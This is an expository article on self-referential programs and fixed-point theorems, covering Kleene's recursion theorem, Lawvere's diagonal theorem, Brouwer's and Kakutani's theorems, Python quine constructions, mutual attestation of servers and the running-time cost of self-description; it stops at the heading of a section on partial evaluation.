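# Programs and agents that refer to, model and predict themselves: fixed-point constructions and their cost

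## Programs as data, fixed points and self-reference

In the theory of computation, a program is self-referential if it can use its own text as data while it runs. Such a program can print its source code, measure its length, check whether an input is a copy of itself, or pass its text to another program for analysis. The subject dates from the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel built sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves and Stephen Kleene proved that every ordinary programming language contains self-referential programs. Both used a fixed-point argument, a proof that some transformation leaves something unchanged. Fixed-point theorems from topology, a different branch of mathematics, show how a forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Anyone who designs an agent that reasons about its own code or future choices ends up using one of these two kinds of theorem and needs to know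 which kind it is.

### Programs that take programs as input

A program is a finite text, and programs can read texts, so a program can take another program, or a copy of itself, as input. Jones and Simonsen, in *Programs = Data = First-Class Citizens in a Computational World*, trace this technique to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable functions. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, defines a programming language so that its set of programs is a subset of its set of data. Kleene coded programs as natural numbers, while Jones, who cares about running time, codes them as trees, much as Lisp does.

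The notation ⟦p⟧(d) denotes the result of running program p on data d. Because p may run forever on d and give no result, a program in general computes a partial function, which may have no value at some inputs. Two partial functions are equal when they have values at the same inputs and those values agree.

A programming language can rule out endless loops, but if a computer can interpret the language, it also leaves out some function that an always-halting program could compute. This follows from a short proof that Higuchi (2025) gives in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*. Suppose a single program F always halts with 0 or 1, and suppose that for every other program that does so there is a number n such that F(n, m) is that program's answer on m. The program h(m) = 1 − F(m, m) also always halts with 0 or 1, so some number k must stand for it. Then F(k, k) = 1 − F(k, k), which neither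 0 nor 1 satisfies, so no such F exists.

Two programs that handle other programs turn up throughout the theory. A universal program runs whatever program it receives:

⟦univ⟧(p, d) = ⟦p⟧(d) for every p and d.

A universal program takes a program p and an input d and does what p would do on d, so if p loops on d, the universal program loops too. A Python interpreter written in Python is a universal program, and programmers call this kind a self-interpreter.

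A specialiser takes a program with two inputs, together with a value for the first input, and returns a new program with that value built in:

⟦⟦spec⟧(p, s)⟧(d) = ⟦p⟧(s, d) for every p, s and d.

A specialiser takes a program p and a value for one of p's inputs, and produces a version of p with that value built in. Logicians know the existence of such a program as the S-m-n theorem. For example, if p is "read q and d; write q × d" and the value of q is 7, Jones's specialiser removes q from the list of inputs and adds an assignment at the start, which gives "read d; set q to 7; write q × d". The specialiser only edits p and never runs it, so it finishes even when p would not. Since programs are data, the built-in value can be the text of a program, even p itself. The new program then contains p's text, but not yet its own, which is longer.

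### Exact self-reference: the diagonal theorems

A fixed point of a transformation f is an x with f(x) = x. Adding one has no fixed point among the numbers, and adding a blank line at the end has none among program texts. But the blank line doesn't change how a program behaves, and behaviour is what matters for programs. So a program is called a semantic fixed point of a transformation if it behaves the same before and after the transformation. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) states the general result: "Every computable syntactic program transformation has a semantic fixed point." If we number all programs, adding one to a program's number is such a transformation, so some program number e computes the same function as program number e + 1. Higuchi stresses that the two numbers remain different.

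A text can refer to itself without a word like "this". In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, Yanofsky gives an example due to the philosopher W. V. Quine. It consists of the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" written twice in a row, with quotation marks around the first copy only.

The resulting sentence describes an operation on a phrase, and anyone who carries out the operation gets the sentence back. Gödel's diagonal lemma uses the same construction in arithmetic, with code numbers in place of quotation marks. Let α be any property of numbers that arithmetic can express, and let β(v) be the formula "putting the numeral for v into formula number v gives a sentence whose code number has property α". Let e be the code number of this formula, and let G be β(e). Putting the numeral for e into formula number e gives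 G itself, so the theory proves that G holds exactly when the code number of G has property α. If α is the property of being the code number of a sentence with no proof in the theory, G is Gödel's unprovable sentence. Kleene's recursion theorem is the counterpart for programs. For every two-input program p, there is a program q that acts on any input d as p acts on q's text together with d.

In 1969 F. William Lawvere found the common pattern. His theorem can be stated for a table whose rows and columns carry the same labels. If every permitted function from labels to entries appears as a row, then every permitted operation on the entries leaves some entry unchanged. For the proof, applying a permitted operation g to each entry on the diagonal gives a permitted function from labels to entries, so the result is some row a of the table. The entry in row a at column a then equals g of itself,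 which means g leaves it unchanged.

People use the theorem at least as often in reverse. If some operation changes every possible entry, the table must lack a row. The flip of 0 and 1 is such an operation:

| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| row 2 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| flipped diagonal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last line differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1 and from row 2 in column 2. If we add it as a fourth row, with a fourth column to match, a line built the same way from the new diagonal will differ from all four rows.

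In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, Lawvere had in mind the arguments of Cantor (no set has as many members as it has subsets), Russell (no set contains exactly the sets that are not members of themselves), Gödel, and Tarski (a consistent arithmetic cannot define its own truth). Yanofsky restates Lawvere's theorem without category theory and applies the same scheme to Turing's halting problem, the recursion theorem, and John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines.

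The theorem's consequences depend heavily on which functions are permitted. In ordinary set theory every function is permitted, and Higuchi shows that a table can then be complete only if all its entries have the same value, so there the theorem only gives impossibility results. Computation permits fewer functions, and the universal program supplies a complete table of them, with ⟦univ⟧(p, d) in row p and column d. The flip leaves this table complete because programs are allowed to run forever, which lets them refer to themselves without contradiction. Let h be the program that runs its input x on x and flips the answer. Run on its own text, h would have to return the flip of its own answer. Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this, so h never halts there, and "no answer" is the fixed point. Higuchi cautions that each application of the unified theorem still needs its own coding and its own notion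 of equality, and that Kleene's result does not follow from simply putting the universal program into a theorem about ordinary functions.

### Values that agree with themselves: the topological theorems

Brouwer's theorem is that every continuous map (one without jumps) from a closed ball to itself has a fixed point, in any finite number of dimensions. In one dimension the ball is an interval, and a sketch is enough to show this. The graph of a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the line y = x and ends on or below it, so it meets the line somewhere.

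Suppose a traffic service announces a probability x that a road will jam, and drivers react so that the true probability becomes 0.8 − 0.6x. Announcing 0.8 makes the true probability 0.32. Announcing 0.5 makes it 0.5, so that forecast is right, because 0.5 is a fixed point. The flip from the table, x ↦ 1 − x, has no fixed point if x must be 0 or 1, but it has one at ½ if x can also be any probability in between.

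A map that jumps may have no fixed point. If the road is certain to jam when the announced probability of a jam is below ½ and certain to stay clear otherwise, no announcement is correct. Kakutani's theorem handles such cases by letting the map take a set of values at each point. If the map takes every value from 0 to 1 at ½, then ½ is one of its own values, which makes it a fixed point. The theorem requires that the map send each point of a compact convex set to a non-empty convex subset of that set, and that its graph be closed. *Fixed Point Discussion*, a post from a sequence on such theorems in research on agents, lists the theorem's uses: it proves the existence of Nash equilibria in games, equilibrium prices in markets, and reflective oracles, which are devices that answer probability questions about programs able to query the same device.

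These theorems are less useful to a builder than the diagonal ones. The crossing argument shows that a fixed point exists but doesn't locate it, and there may be several with no principled way to choose between them. For example, x ↦ x² leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged. A reader's comment under *Fixed Point Discussion* mentions a harder case, a computable continuous map of the unit square to itself that has no computable fixed point. Iteration sometimes approaches a fixed point. In the traffic example, using each true probability as the next announcement gives 0.8, 0.32, 0.608, 0.435 and so on towards 0.5. The post treats convergence results like this one as a third family. But iteration doesn't always converge. On the flip, starting from 0.2, it alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

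The Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked, in connection with decision theory for AI systems, whether the two families could be one theorem. McCallum (2020) addresses this question in *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere*. Deriving Brouwer's theorem directly from Lawvere's would need a space A whose points label all continuous functions from A to [0, 1], with the labelling itself continuous. McCallum argues that no such space exists, roughly because Lawvere's proof constructs its fixed point and Brouwer's theorem has no constructive proof. He recovers Brouwer's theorem only from a generalised Lawvere theorem, in which rows and columns share the same points but have different topologies. Bauer and Hanson (2024), in *The Countable Reals*, build a mathematical universe in which the natural numbers can list all the real numbers. Brouwer's theorem does follow from Lawvere's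 in that universe, but without the law of excluded middle or the axiom of countable choice. In ordinary mathematics, it seems safest to treat the two theorems as separate tools, Lawvere's for exact text and Brouwer's for numbers that must be self-consistent.

### The regress worry and a robot with a mirror

An old reason to doubt that any machine could have a complete description of itself is that the description would never end. Case draws this in *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*. If machine M contains a complete model of M, that model must contain a model of itself, and so on without end, so M would be infinite and therefore not a machine. Yanofsky states a related puzzle about order. Building a machine that outputs its own description seems to require having the description before the machine exists.

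John Case, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, illustrates self-reference with a robot whose transparent front makes its whole mechanism visible. The robot faces a mirror and a writing board. It looks in the mirror and copies its mechanism onto the board part by part, correcting for the reversal of left and right. It can then do with the copy anything that an algorithm can do with data. Case points out on his page *Machine Self-Reference* that the copy is outside the robot, so complete low-level self-knowledge requires no infinite regress.

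The robot contains a procedure for making its description, rather than the description itself, which the regress argument assumed had to be one of the machine's parts. The procedure is a finite mechanism, and it appears on the board like any other part.

The board shows the robot's mechanism at rest, which Case calls a quiescent self-model, but it does not show the board itself. A running picture of the robot and everything written on the board at that moment would have to include itself, and the regress would return. For a program, the corresponding distinction is between the source text, which is fixed and finite, and the contents of memory, which change as the program runs. Programs also have no mirror, so Case substitutes a mechanism like the one by which a single-celled organism replicates. In programming terms, the specialiser does this job.

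### Text, behaviour and output

Case distinguishes a machine's wiring diagram from higher-level descriptions of how it tends to behave. His example for a machine is "I compute a strictly increasing mathematical function", and his example for a person is being grumpy 85% of the time when getting up. Such higher-level descriptions, when an agent contains them about its own behavior, are self-models, and they may be exact or approximate. Self-prediction, by contrast, means stating one's own outputs, or giving probabilities for them, before producing them.

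A program can obtain its own text by copying, but an exact self-model takes more, because no general method can determine a program's behaviour from its text. Higuchi contrasts asking whether a program's source contains a certain character, which anyone can check by looking, with asking whether the program returns zero on every input, which no program can answer correctly for all programs. Given any program e and input x, one can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs e on x, and then returns zero. The new program always returns zero exactly when e halts on x, so a method for answering the second question would solve the halting problem. A proof may still succeed in particular cases, and Case considers the wiring diagram the more basic kind of self-knowledge because a strong enough theory can sometimes derive the behavioural kind from it. An approximate self-model can do without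 the text, as in the case of the grumpy riser, who has never seen a wiring diagram and has only kept count of the mornings.

Self-prediction adds two requirements. The prediction must arrive before the output, and it must still be correct once it has arrived. Case's proof that no machine predicts halting for all machines relies on the second requirement. Given a candidate predictor, the mirror robot copies itself, shows the predictor the copy, and then does the opposite of what the predictor outputs, so the predictor is wrong about this robot. The robot's complete self-description makes this construction possible.

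A smaller program separates all three notions. It has its own complete text and must print "yes" or "no". It first predicts which word it will print, using a method that always halts, and then prints the other word. The program's correct self-model, that it halts and prints the opposite of its prediction, is easy to state and prove, yet every prediction it makes is false. An observer with the same text can find out which word it prints by running it, provided the program never receives the observer's answer.

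## Writing a program that has its own source code

To write a program that uses its own text, a programmer can first write one that expects somebody else to supply the text. The result is a program p with two inputs, a program text q and some ordinary data d. Kleene's recursion theorem turns p into a program p* that takes only d, because p* works out its own text and uses it as q:

⟦p*⟧(d) = ⟦p⟧(p*, d) for every d.

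If p ignores d and returns q, then p* prints its own source code. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose sentence about quotation uses the same trick. If p checks whether q and d are the same text, then p* checks whether its input is its own source code. The theorem holds for every p, so for any computation a program can perform on a text, some program performs it on its own source code.

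Kleene stated and proved the second recursion theorem in the last two lines of a section of a short 1938 paper on ordinal numbers (Moschovakis 2010, *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*). When students asked how he had found the proof, he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he had "fiddled around" with the S-m-n theorem. Terwijn (2024), in *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory*, traces the idea to the lambda calculus, a formal language in which any function can take itself as its argument. Given a function F, we can define a function W that applies its input x to itself and passes the result to F, so that W(x) = F(x(x)). Then W(W) = F(W(W)), so W(W) is a fixed point of F. Kleene's proof follows the same plan, but specialises x to x instead of applying x to x.

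### The proof in two steps

The proof needs the specialiser, which satisfies ⟦⟦spec⟧(p, s)⟧(d) = ⟦p⟧(s, d).

The first step is to build, from p, a program r that also has two inputs q and d. It specialises q to q, which means that it builds q's own text into q as the first input. Then it passes the resulting program to p, together with d:

⟦r⟧(q, d) = ⟦p⟧(⟦spec⟧(q, q), d) for every q and d.

Such an r exists because p and the specialiser are both programs, and r only has to run one after the other. The second step is to specialise r to its own text:

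p* = ⟦spec⟧(r, r).

Each line of the following chain uses one definition.

| Equation | Reason |
|---|---|
| ⟦p*⟧(d) = ⟦⟦spec⟧(r, r)⟧(d) | definition of p* |
| = ⟦r⟧(r, d) | equation for the specialiser, with r as the program and also as the built-in value |
| = ⟦p⟧(⟦spec⟧(r, r), d) | definition of r, with r in place of q |
| = ⟦p⟧(p*, d) | definition of p* |

The programmer evaluates ⟦spec⟧(r, r) once to produce p*, and p* evaluates it again whenever it runs. The inputs are the same, so the result is p* each time. The program p* therefore contains r, which is shorter than p*, and a method for computing p* from r. Jones observes that neither step uses a universal program, and he carries out the whole construction in a tiny language that has assignments but no tests or loops.

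### The recipe in Python

In Python, a two-input program can be a text that uses the variable q without setting it and, if it needs d, reads it from standard input. The specialiser then only has to add a line at the top that sets q. The built-in function `repr` converts a string to the form it would have in source code, with quotation marks around it and `\n` for each line break.

```python
def spec(p, s):
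    return 'q = ' + repr(s) + '\n' + p

def fix(p):
    r = "q = 'q = ' + repr(q) + '\\n' + q\n" + p
    return spec(r, r)

print(fix("print(q, end='')\n"), end='')
```

The first line of r is the body of `spec` with q in both places, so it specialises q to q. The rest of r is p. The last line of the listing applies the recipe to the program that prints q, and the output is a quine:

```python
q = "q = 'q = ' + repr(q) + '\\n' + q\nprint(q, end='')\n"
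q = 'q = ' + repr(q) + '\n' + q
print(q, end='')
```

Line 1 stores the text of r in q as data. Lines 2 and 3 are r itself, run as code. Line 2 joins `q = `, a quoted copy of r, a line break and an unquoted copy of r, which gives the complete three-line program. Line 3 prints it.

The text of r appears twice, once as code that runs and once as a string. The program needs the string because it can't read its code as a string. The string can't hold the whole program, because it would then have to contain itself and its quotation marks, and so be longer than itself. Line 2 therefore uses the string twice, with quotation marks to recreate line 1 and without them to recreate lines 2 and 3.

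With a different p, the same function `fix` produces a program that recognises its own text. The call `fix("import sys\nprint(sys.stdin.read() == q)\n")` returns a program that prints True if its input is an exact copy of its source file and False otherwise, even if the only difference is an extra space. A program can also use a number derived from its text. The call `fix("print(len(q))\n")` returns

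```python
q = "q = 'q = ' + repr(q) + '\\n' + q\nprint(len(q))\n"
q = 'q = ' + repr(q) + '\n' + q
print(len(q))
```

which prints 102, the number of characters in the file, counting the three line breaks. If p is `import hashlib` followed by `print(hashlib.sha256(q.encode()).hexdigest())`, the program prints the SHA-256 hash of its own file, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. A programmer who tried to paste the hash into the file as a constant would change the file, and the hash with it.

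These programs never read the file they run from. If someone edits line 3 of the quine by hand and leaves line 1 alone, the program still computes its old text, which is now wrong. Case's robot would see such a change in the mirror. A program made by `fix` has a correct copy of itself only while its string and code match.

### Uses of one's own text

In *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, Fenner (2024) turns the theorem into a rule for writing algorithms, under which the instructions for a program R may mention the text of R wherever convenient. Moschovakis quotes the logician Leo Harrington's version, "You need a number z̃? You got it!", where z̃ is the code number of the program being written.

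A program that uses only the length of its own source code is enough to prove that no optimiser can reduce every program to its minimal length. A program is minimal if no shorter program does the same thing. Suppose some program could list infinitely many minimal programs. Let R run this lister until it prints a program M that is longer than R, and then run M on R's own input. R does what M does and is shorter, so M is not minimal. The lister therefore can't exist, and neither can the optimiser, since its outputs would provide such a list. One of Fenner's exercises extends the argument to optimisers that only have to reduce each program to at most the square of its minimal length.

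Jones's examples combine the theorem with a universal program. In one, p returns 1 if d is 0, and otherwise runs q on d − 1 and multiplies the result by d. Then ⟦p*⟧(0) = 1 and ⟦p*⟧(d + 1) = (d + 1) × ⟦p*⟧(d), so p* computes factorials although p contains no recursive call. The construction therefore makes recursion possible even on Turing machines, which have no instruction for calling themselves, though the resulting programs can be very slow. In another example, p treats d as a program and runs it on q. Then ⟦p*⟧(d) = ⟦d⟧(p*), so p* runs its input as a program, with p* itself as the data.

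*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* distinguishes the factorial example from self-reference that needs the program's text. The factorial program only runs q, so any other program with the same behaviour would work, but the self-recogniser and the length program depend on the exact characters. Fenner takes the theorem to show that machines can be made self-aware. That seems too strong, since a three-line quine satisfies the theorem and does nothing with its complete text except print it.

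### A program that behaves like its own transform

The statement that every computable program transformation has a semantic fixed point is Hartley Rogers's form of the theorem. If a program f halts on every program text and returns a program text, then some program e satisfies

⟦e⟧(d) = ⟦⟦f⟧(e)⟧(d) for every d.

Fenner derives each form from the other. To get Rogers's form from Kleene's, let p apply f to q and then run the resulting program on d. The program p* then applies f to its own text and runs the result, so it behaves like ⟦f⟧(p*) and is the required e. To get Kleene's form from Rogers's, take any p and let f map each q to p specialised to q, so that ⟦f⟧(q) = ⟦spec⟧(p, q). Rogers's form gives an e with ⟦e⟧(d) = ⟦⟦spec⟧(p, e)⟧(d) = ⟦p⟧(e, d), which is Kleene's equation. The first derivation needs a universal program, because p has to run whatever text f returns, while the second needs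 only the specialiser.

Rogers's form implies that no automatic editing tool can change the behaviour of every program. Terwijn describes a theorem of Arslanov's about how much extra information a tool would need to do this. The theorem applies to any set whose members a program can list. A tool with access to such a set can change every program's behaviour only if the set contains enough information to solve the halting problem.

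Because e and ⟦f⟧(e) differ in text, one can be a quine while the other isn't, even though they behave identically. Let p be the program that prints q, let f specialise p to its input, and let e be the three-line quine above. Then ⟦f⟧(e) has two statements, one that sets q to a string containing all of e and one that prints q. Both programs print the text of e, so e prints its own text and ⟦f⟧(e) prints the text of a different, shorter program. Higuchi makes the corresponding distinction for code numbers, between a number whose program outputs that number and a number that some transformation leaves unchanged.

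Some transformations depend only on incidental features of a program's text. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* describes one that adds 1 to a program's code number if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd. What a fixed point of this transformation computes depends on how programs happen to be numbered. The thesis finds no clear use for such fixed points outside diagonal arguments and some kinds of reflection.

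### Moss's construction and his classification of quines

Moss (2023), in *Algebra of Self-Expression*, sets Kleene's proof beside his own proof, which needs no specialiser. From p he builds a program m that writes programs. When m receives a text x, it writes a program that finds the output of x on x and passes this output to p along with d:

⟦⟦m⟧(x)⟧(d) = ⟦p⟧(⟦x⟧(x), d).

Now let p* be ⟦m⟧(m), the program that m outputs when given its own text. Substituting m for x gives ⟦p*⟧(d) = ⟦p⟧(⟦m⟧(m), d) = ⟦p⟧(p*, d). The program obtains its own text by editing r in Kleene's proof and by running m in Moss's. Fenner's proof for Turing machines is Moss's construction in different notation.

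Moss also asks how many quines there are, ignoring inessential variations. He allows only the empty program, running one program after another, applying one program to another, and a program diag that turns any x into the instructions "write x, then do x". These allow exactly two quines: the empty program, which prints nothing, and diag applied to diag. No two different programs print each other. Adding a program that turns x into instructions for writing x leaves the number of quines at two, but creates exactly two pairs of programs that print each other, and longer cycles of every length. Real languages have many more quines, because a programmer can add comments or rename variables. Moss's result is about the equations, and he attributes the variety to the many ways a language can express diag. He also notes that the Python quines he found online rely on string substitution, which his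 equations don't cover.

### Two programs with each other's text

Two servers that exchange confidential data may each need to check the other's software first, usually by comparing a hash of that software with an expected value. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, explains why the programmers can't just paste the expected values into the programs. Pasting program B's hash into program A changes A's hash. Updating A's hash in B then changes B's hash, so the hash stored in A is out of date. If only A had to check B, pasting would work, because B wouldn't need to contain A's hash.

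Raymond Smullyan extended Kleene's theorem to such cases. For any programs a and b with three inputs, there are programs R and S such that, for every d,

⟦R⟧(d) = ⟦a⟧(R, S, d) and ⟦S⟧(d) = ⟦b⟧(R, S, d).

Fenner proves this with two programs, E and F, that write programs as Moss's m does. Given two texts M and N, E writes a program that runs M on the pair (M, N), runs N on the same pair, and passes both outputs and d to a. F does the same with b in place of a. Let R be the program E writes from the pair (E, F), and S the program F writes from the same pair. When R runs, it runs E on (E, F), which gives R, and F on (E, F), which gives S. So a receives the texts of both R and S, and b receives them when S runs.

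For a working programmer, Imamura's method is easier. It treats the two programs as a single system and gives them the same data. In Python:

```python
def pair(a, b):
    head = "text = lambda i: 't = ' + repr(t) + '\\n' + t[i]\n"
    t = [head + a, head + b]
    return ['t = ' + repr(t) + '\n' + code for code in t]

one, two = pair("print(text(1), end='')\n",
                "import sys\nprint(sys.stdin.read() == text(0))\n")
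```

Both programs begin with the same line, which stores a list `t` of two strings. The strings contain the rest of the first program and the rest of the second, in that order. In either program, `text(0)` returns the full source of the first program by adding the opening line to the first string, and `text(1)` does the same for the second. The first program prints the source of the second, and the second prints True only when its input is the source of the first. Fenner sets such a pair as an exercise. Replacing `text(1)` with its hash gives the expected value that a server needs.

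Imamura's tool PyReflect does this for any number of Python programs. An edit to one program changes the shared data t, and therefore the text and hash of every program in the group. If the servers run compiled software, the hash covers the compiled files, so each server has to reproduce the other's files bit for bit from the reconstructed source. Imamura demonstrates this on two of Amazon's isolated virtual machines.

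### Uniqueness, speed and termination

The recursion theorem supplies one solution to an equation that may have others, and two solutions for the same p can differ in behaviour as well as in text. For example, adding a comment line to the p that prints the length of q doesn't change what p does, so applying `fix` to the commented version gives a program that also satisfies the equation for the original p. But this program is longer than 102 characters, so it prints a larger number.

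The theorem also doesn't guarantee that p* is a sensible way to compute its function. For example, if p ignores q and returns d, then p* computes the identity function, but it first builds a complete copy of its own text that it never uses.

Termination depends entirely on p. Assembling the text always finishes, so p* halts on d exactly when p halts on p* and d. Jones considers the case in which p is the universal program. The equation becomes

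⟦p*⟧(d) = ⟦univ⟧(p*, d) = ⟦p*⟧(d),

which is true of every program whatsoever. A program that prints 1 and stops is a solution. The construction nevertheless returns one particular program, which in Python consists of the usual first two lines followed by `exec(q)`, the instruction to run the text in q. That program assembles its own text and runs it, and the copy assembles its text and runs it, without ever producing anything. (A real Python system gives up with an error when the calls are nested too deeply.) The equation permits p* to halt, but the construction makes it loop.

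In another of Fenner's exercises, an equation specifies a program R that, given empty input, runs itself on empty input and reverses the answer. Every program that satisfies this equation runs forever on that input, like the program h that flips its own answer.

### Programming systems with and without self-reference

Python and other ordinary languages have a specialiser, because inserting a line at the top of a program is easy. In such a language p* always exists, and a program like `fix` can find it. Logicians also study artificial systems that number all the partial computable functions and have a universal program but no computable specialiser. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* regards these systems as pathological for programming. They help show which assumptions self-reference depends on. Greg Riccardi found numberings that have fixed points of Rogers's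 kind but not of Kleene's, so the two forms are not equivalent in every numbering. This fits the derivation of Kleene's form from Rogers's, which used the specialiser.

A programming system can guarantee that self-referring programs exist without providing an algorithm to construct them. Case and Moelius (2011) distinguish two versions of the recursion theorem on this basis. In the constructive version, an algorithm converts any p into a suitable p*. In the weaker version, every p has a suitable p*, but there may be no general method for finding it.

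Case and his students treat self-reference as a control structure, which is a way to make a new program out of given programs or data. If-then-else is also a control structure. It is called denotational because what the new program computes depends only on what its parts compute, whereas self-reference also depends on the program's text. *Machine Self-Reference* reports a theorem by James Royer, another of Case's students, that neither self-reference nor if-then-else can be built from the other alone, so a system can have one without the other. The two together are enough to build every control structure.

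Royer's theorem concerns the constructive version. He also proved that no collection of computable denotational control structures picks out exactly the systems in which that version holds, and the same is true of the weaker version. But Case and Moelius found that no denotational control structure complements the weaker version in the way that if-then-else complements the constructive one. They did find non-denotational control structures that complement it, and some are so close to being denotational that Case and Moelius suggest calling them "quasi-denotational".

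## What a self-description costs, and cheaper ways to get one

Kleene's theorem guarantees a self-referring program p* for every two-input program p, but p* may be too slow to use. Hansen, Nikolajsen and colleagues programmed the standard proofs in a small Lisp-like language and found the resulting programs "far too inefficient for practical use" (*Experiments with Implementations of Two Theoretical Constructions*, 1989).

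Self-description takes computing time at three stages. The programmer runs the specialiser once to build p*. Every run of p* then begins with a set-up phase, in which p* rebuilds its own text before reading its input d. After that, p runs on the text and d. In the three-line Python quine, line 2 is the set-up phase and line 3 is p. Building and set-up take little time with a suitable data structure, but the run of p can take exponential time if p uses the text to call itself.

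### Building p* and rebuilding its text

Early proofs represented programs as numbers. A typical encoding raises 2 to the character code of the text's first character, 3 to that of the second, 5 to that of the third and so on through the primes, then multiplies the results. The Python program that prints its own length has 102 characters, so its number would have more than 7,000 digits. To read a single character, a program would have to divide this number repeatedly by that character's prime. Jones calls such constructions "quite impractical to implement". Kleene wanted to know what can be computed at all, so this didn't matter to him.

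Character strings take much less space and time. The program p* that the Python function `fix` makes from p contains p twice, plus 73 characters that are the same for every p and one more for each line break or other symbol that needs an escape in the string. A p of 10,000 characters on 300 lines gives a p* of about 20,400 characters. The computer has to copy the characters, so the time to build p* and the time for each set-up phase grow in proportion to the length of p.

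With tree-structured data, the time needed to build a value s into a program p doesn't depend on the length of p. Guillaume Bonfante and Benjamin Greenbaum proved this in 2013 with a language called TINY, which has assignments and operations to join two trees, take the left part of a tree and take the right part. A TINY program is itself a tree, whose branches hold the input variables, the body and the output variable. The specialiser separates these branches, makes a new assignment that contains a pointer to s, and joins everything together again. The number of steps doesn't grow with p because the specialiser never goes through the body or s.

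This works because parts of the tree can share memory. When printed, p* contains the body of p twice and the body of the specialiser twice, once as code and once inside the quoted program r, but in memory every mention of r can point to the same place. Jones notes that p* may therefore be considerably larger in print than in memory. The constant-time result covers only obtaining the text. A p that prints the text, or compares it with an input, still has to go through all of it.

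Without pointers, the set-up phase is slow. Moss's construction uses a language called 1#, in which programs and data are strings of the symbols 1 and #, held in registers. In *The Recursion Theorem*'s version, p* first moves its input d to register 4, then rebuilds its own text using registers 1 to 3, moves d back to register 2, and runs p. Moving a string takes time proportional to its length. Jones implemented 1# with a step counter and found that for a small p the set-up phase took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps, depending on the implementation. Much of this time went into scanning several versions of p symbol by symbol. Kleene's construction in the same language took about twice as long. When Jones changed 1# so that an assignment took constant time, Moss's construction ran about twice as fast.

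A program runs the set-up phase even if it never uses the result. If p ignores q, the running time of p* should be that of p plus a constant. Jones found this in his experiments, but the constant was very large. Bonfante fixed the simplest case by ending the specialiser with a dead-code eliminator, which deletes assignments whose values the program never uses. For the p that ignores q and returns d, this removed all the unnecessary work. No eliminator can find all the dead code in every program, because that would solve the halting problem. It is also less clear where an eliminator would go in Moss's construction, which has no specialiser.

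### A factorial program that stacks up interpreters

In the factorial example, p uses the universal program to run q on d − 1. Hansen and colleagues found that the resulting p* took exponential time to compute n!, rather than time proportional to n, as one might expect.

The slowdown comes from the copy of the universal program inside p*. To compute 3!, p* runs this copy on its own text with input 2. The copy interprets p* step by step until the interpreted p* has to compute 1!. The interpreted p* then starts its own copy of the universal program, so the first copy has to interpret a second one, which interprets p* on input 1. By the time the computation reaches 0!, there are three nested interpreters, and for n! there are n. Moss's construction would have the same problem.

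Suppose that each call needs s steps of its own for the set-up, the test and the multiplication, and that interpretation multiplies running time by b. The total time T(n) then satisfies

T(0) = s and T(n) = s + b × T(n − 1),

which gives T(n) = s × (1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ). The table assumes an overhead of b = 10, s = 100 steps per call, and a computer that performs a billion steps a second. Its last column shows the time if a single interpreter handles all the calls.

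| n | steps with nested interpreters | time | time with one interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111,100 | 0.1 milliseconds | 4 microseconds |
| 5 | 11,111,100 | 11 milliseconds | 6 microseconds |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 19 minutes | 11 microseconds |
| 15 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 years | 16 microseconds |

A better interpreter only postpones the problem. With an overhead of 2 instead of 10, computing 40! would still take two and a half days.

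Hansen and colleagues fixed this by changing the language. They added a constant, written \*, whose value is the text of the running program, and an instruction `univ p d`, which runs p on d. The interpreter already has this text, so it can supply the value of \* immediately. When it reaches a `univ` instruction, it calls itself on p and d instead of interpreting a second interpreter. The factorial program becomes "if d is 0, return 1; otherwise return d times `univ * (d − 1)`", and it takes time proportional to n. For any other p, the program p* runs p with \* as the first input.

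Every program in the language then has to run under the interpreter, including programs that never mention \*. At an overhead of 10, supporting self-reference in one program makes all the others ten times slower. Jones, who was one of the group, later called the extension "somewhat inelegant (even hacky)".

Python programs already pay this price, because they normally run under an interpreter, and `exec(q)` passes the text q to the interpreter that is already running. A factorial program made by `fix` therefore doesn't stack up interpreters:

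```python
env = {'d': 5}
exec(fix("if d == 0: a = 1\nelse: d -= 1; exec(q); d += 1; a *= d\n"), env)
print(env['a'])
```

This prints 120. The program wastefully rebuilds and recompiles its text at each of the six calls, but the work grows only in proportion to n.

### Three grades of interpretation overhead

How much a universal program slows other programs down depends on the language. Let time_p(d) be the number of steps that p takes on d. Jones considers the inequality

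time_univ(p, d) ≤ c × time_p(d)

and distinguishes three grades of overhead by what the factor c may depend on.

| c may depend on | what this guarantees | where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| p and d | the universal program halts whenever p halts | every universal program |
| p only | each program has a maximum slowdown, whatever its input | typical interpreters in Scheme or Prolog |
| neither | one maximum slowdown covers all programs | a small language whose programs have one variable; the lambda calculus under some ways of counting steps |

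Turing's original universal machine interprets programs step by step, but its slowdown on a given program has no upper limit. It keeps the program and the data on the same tape and has to travel between them for every simulated step, so the slowdown grows with the amount of data. Universal programs for register machines have a similar problem, because they have a fixed number of registers and must pack many simulated registers into one to run programs that may use any number. Most uses of the recursion theorem beyond self-printing and self-recognition need a universal program, so they have these slowdowns too.

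An interpreter with tree data and constant-time pointers spends its time in each simulated step mainly on two tasks. It works out which instruction comes next, which in simple interpreters often slows execution by a factor of about ten. It also looks up variables, which usually takes longer in programs that have more of them. This lookup time is why c depends on p in ordinary languages but not in a language with only one variable.

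### Removing the interpreter by partial evaluation

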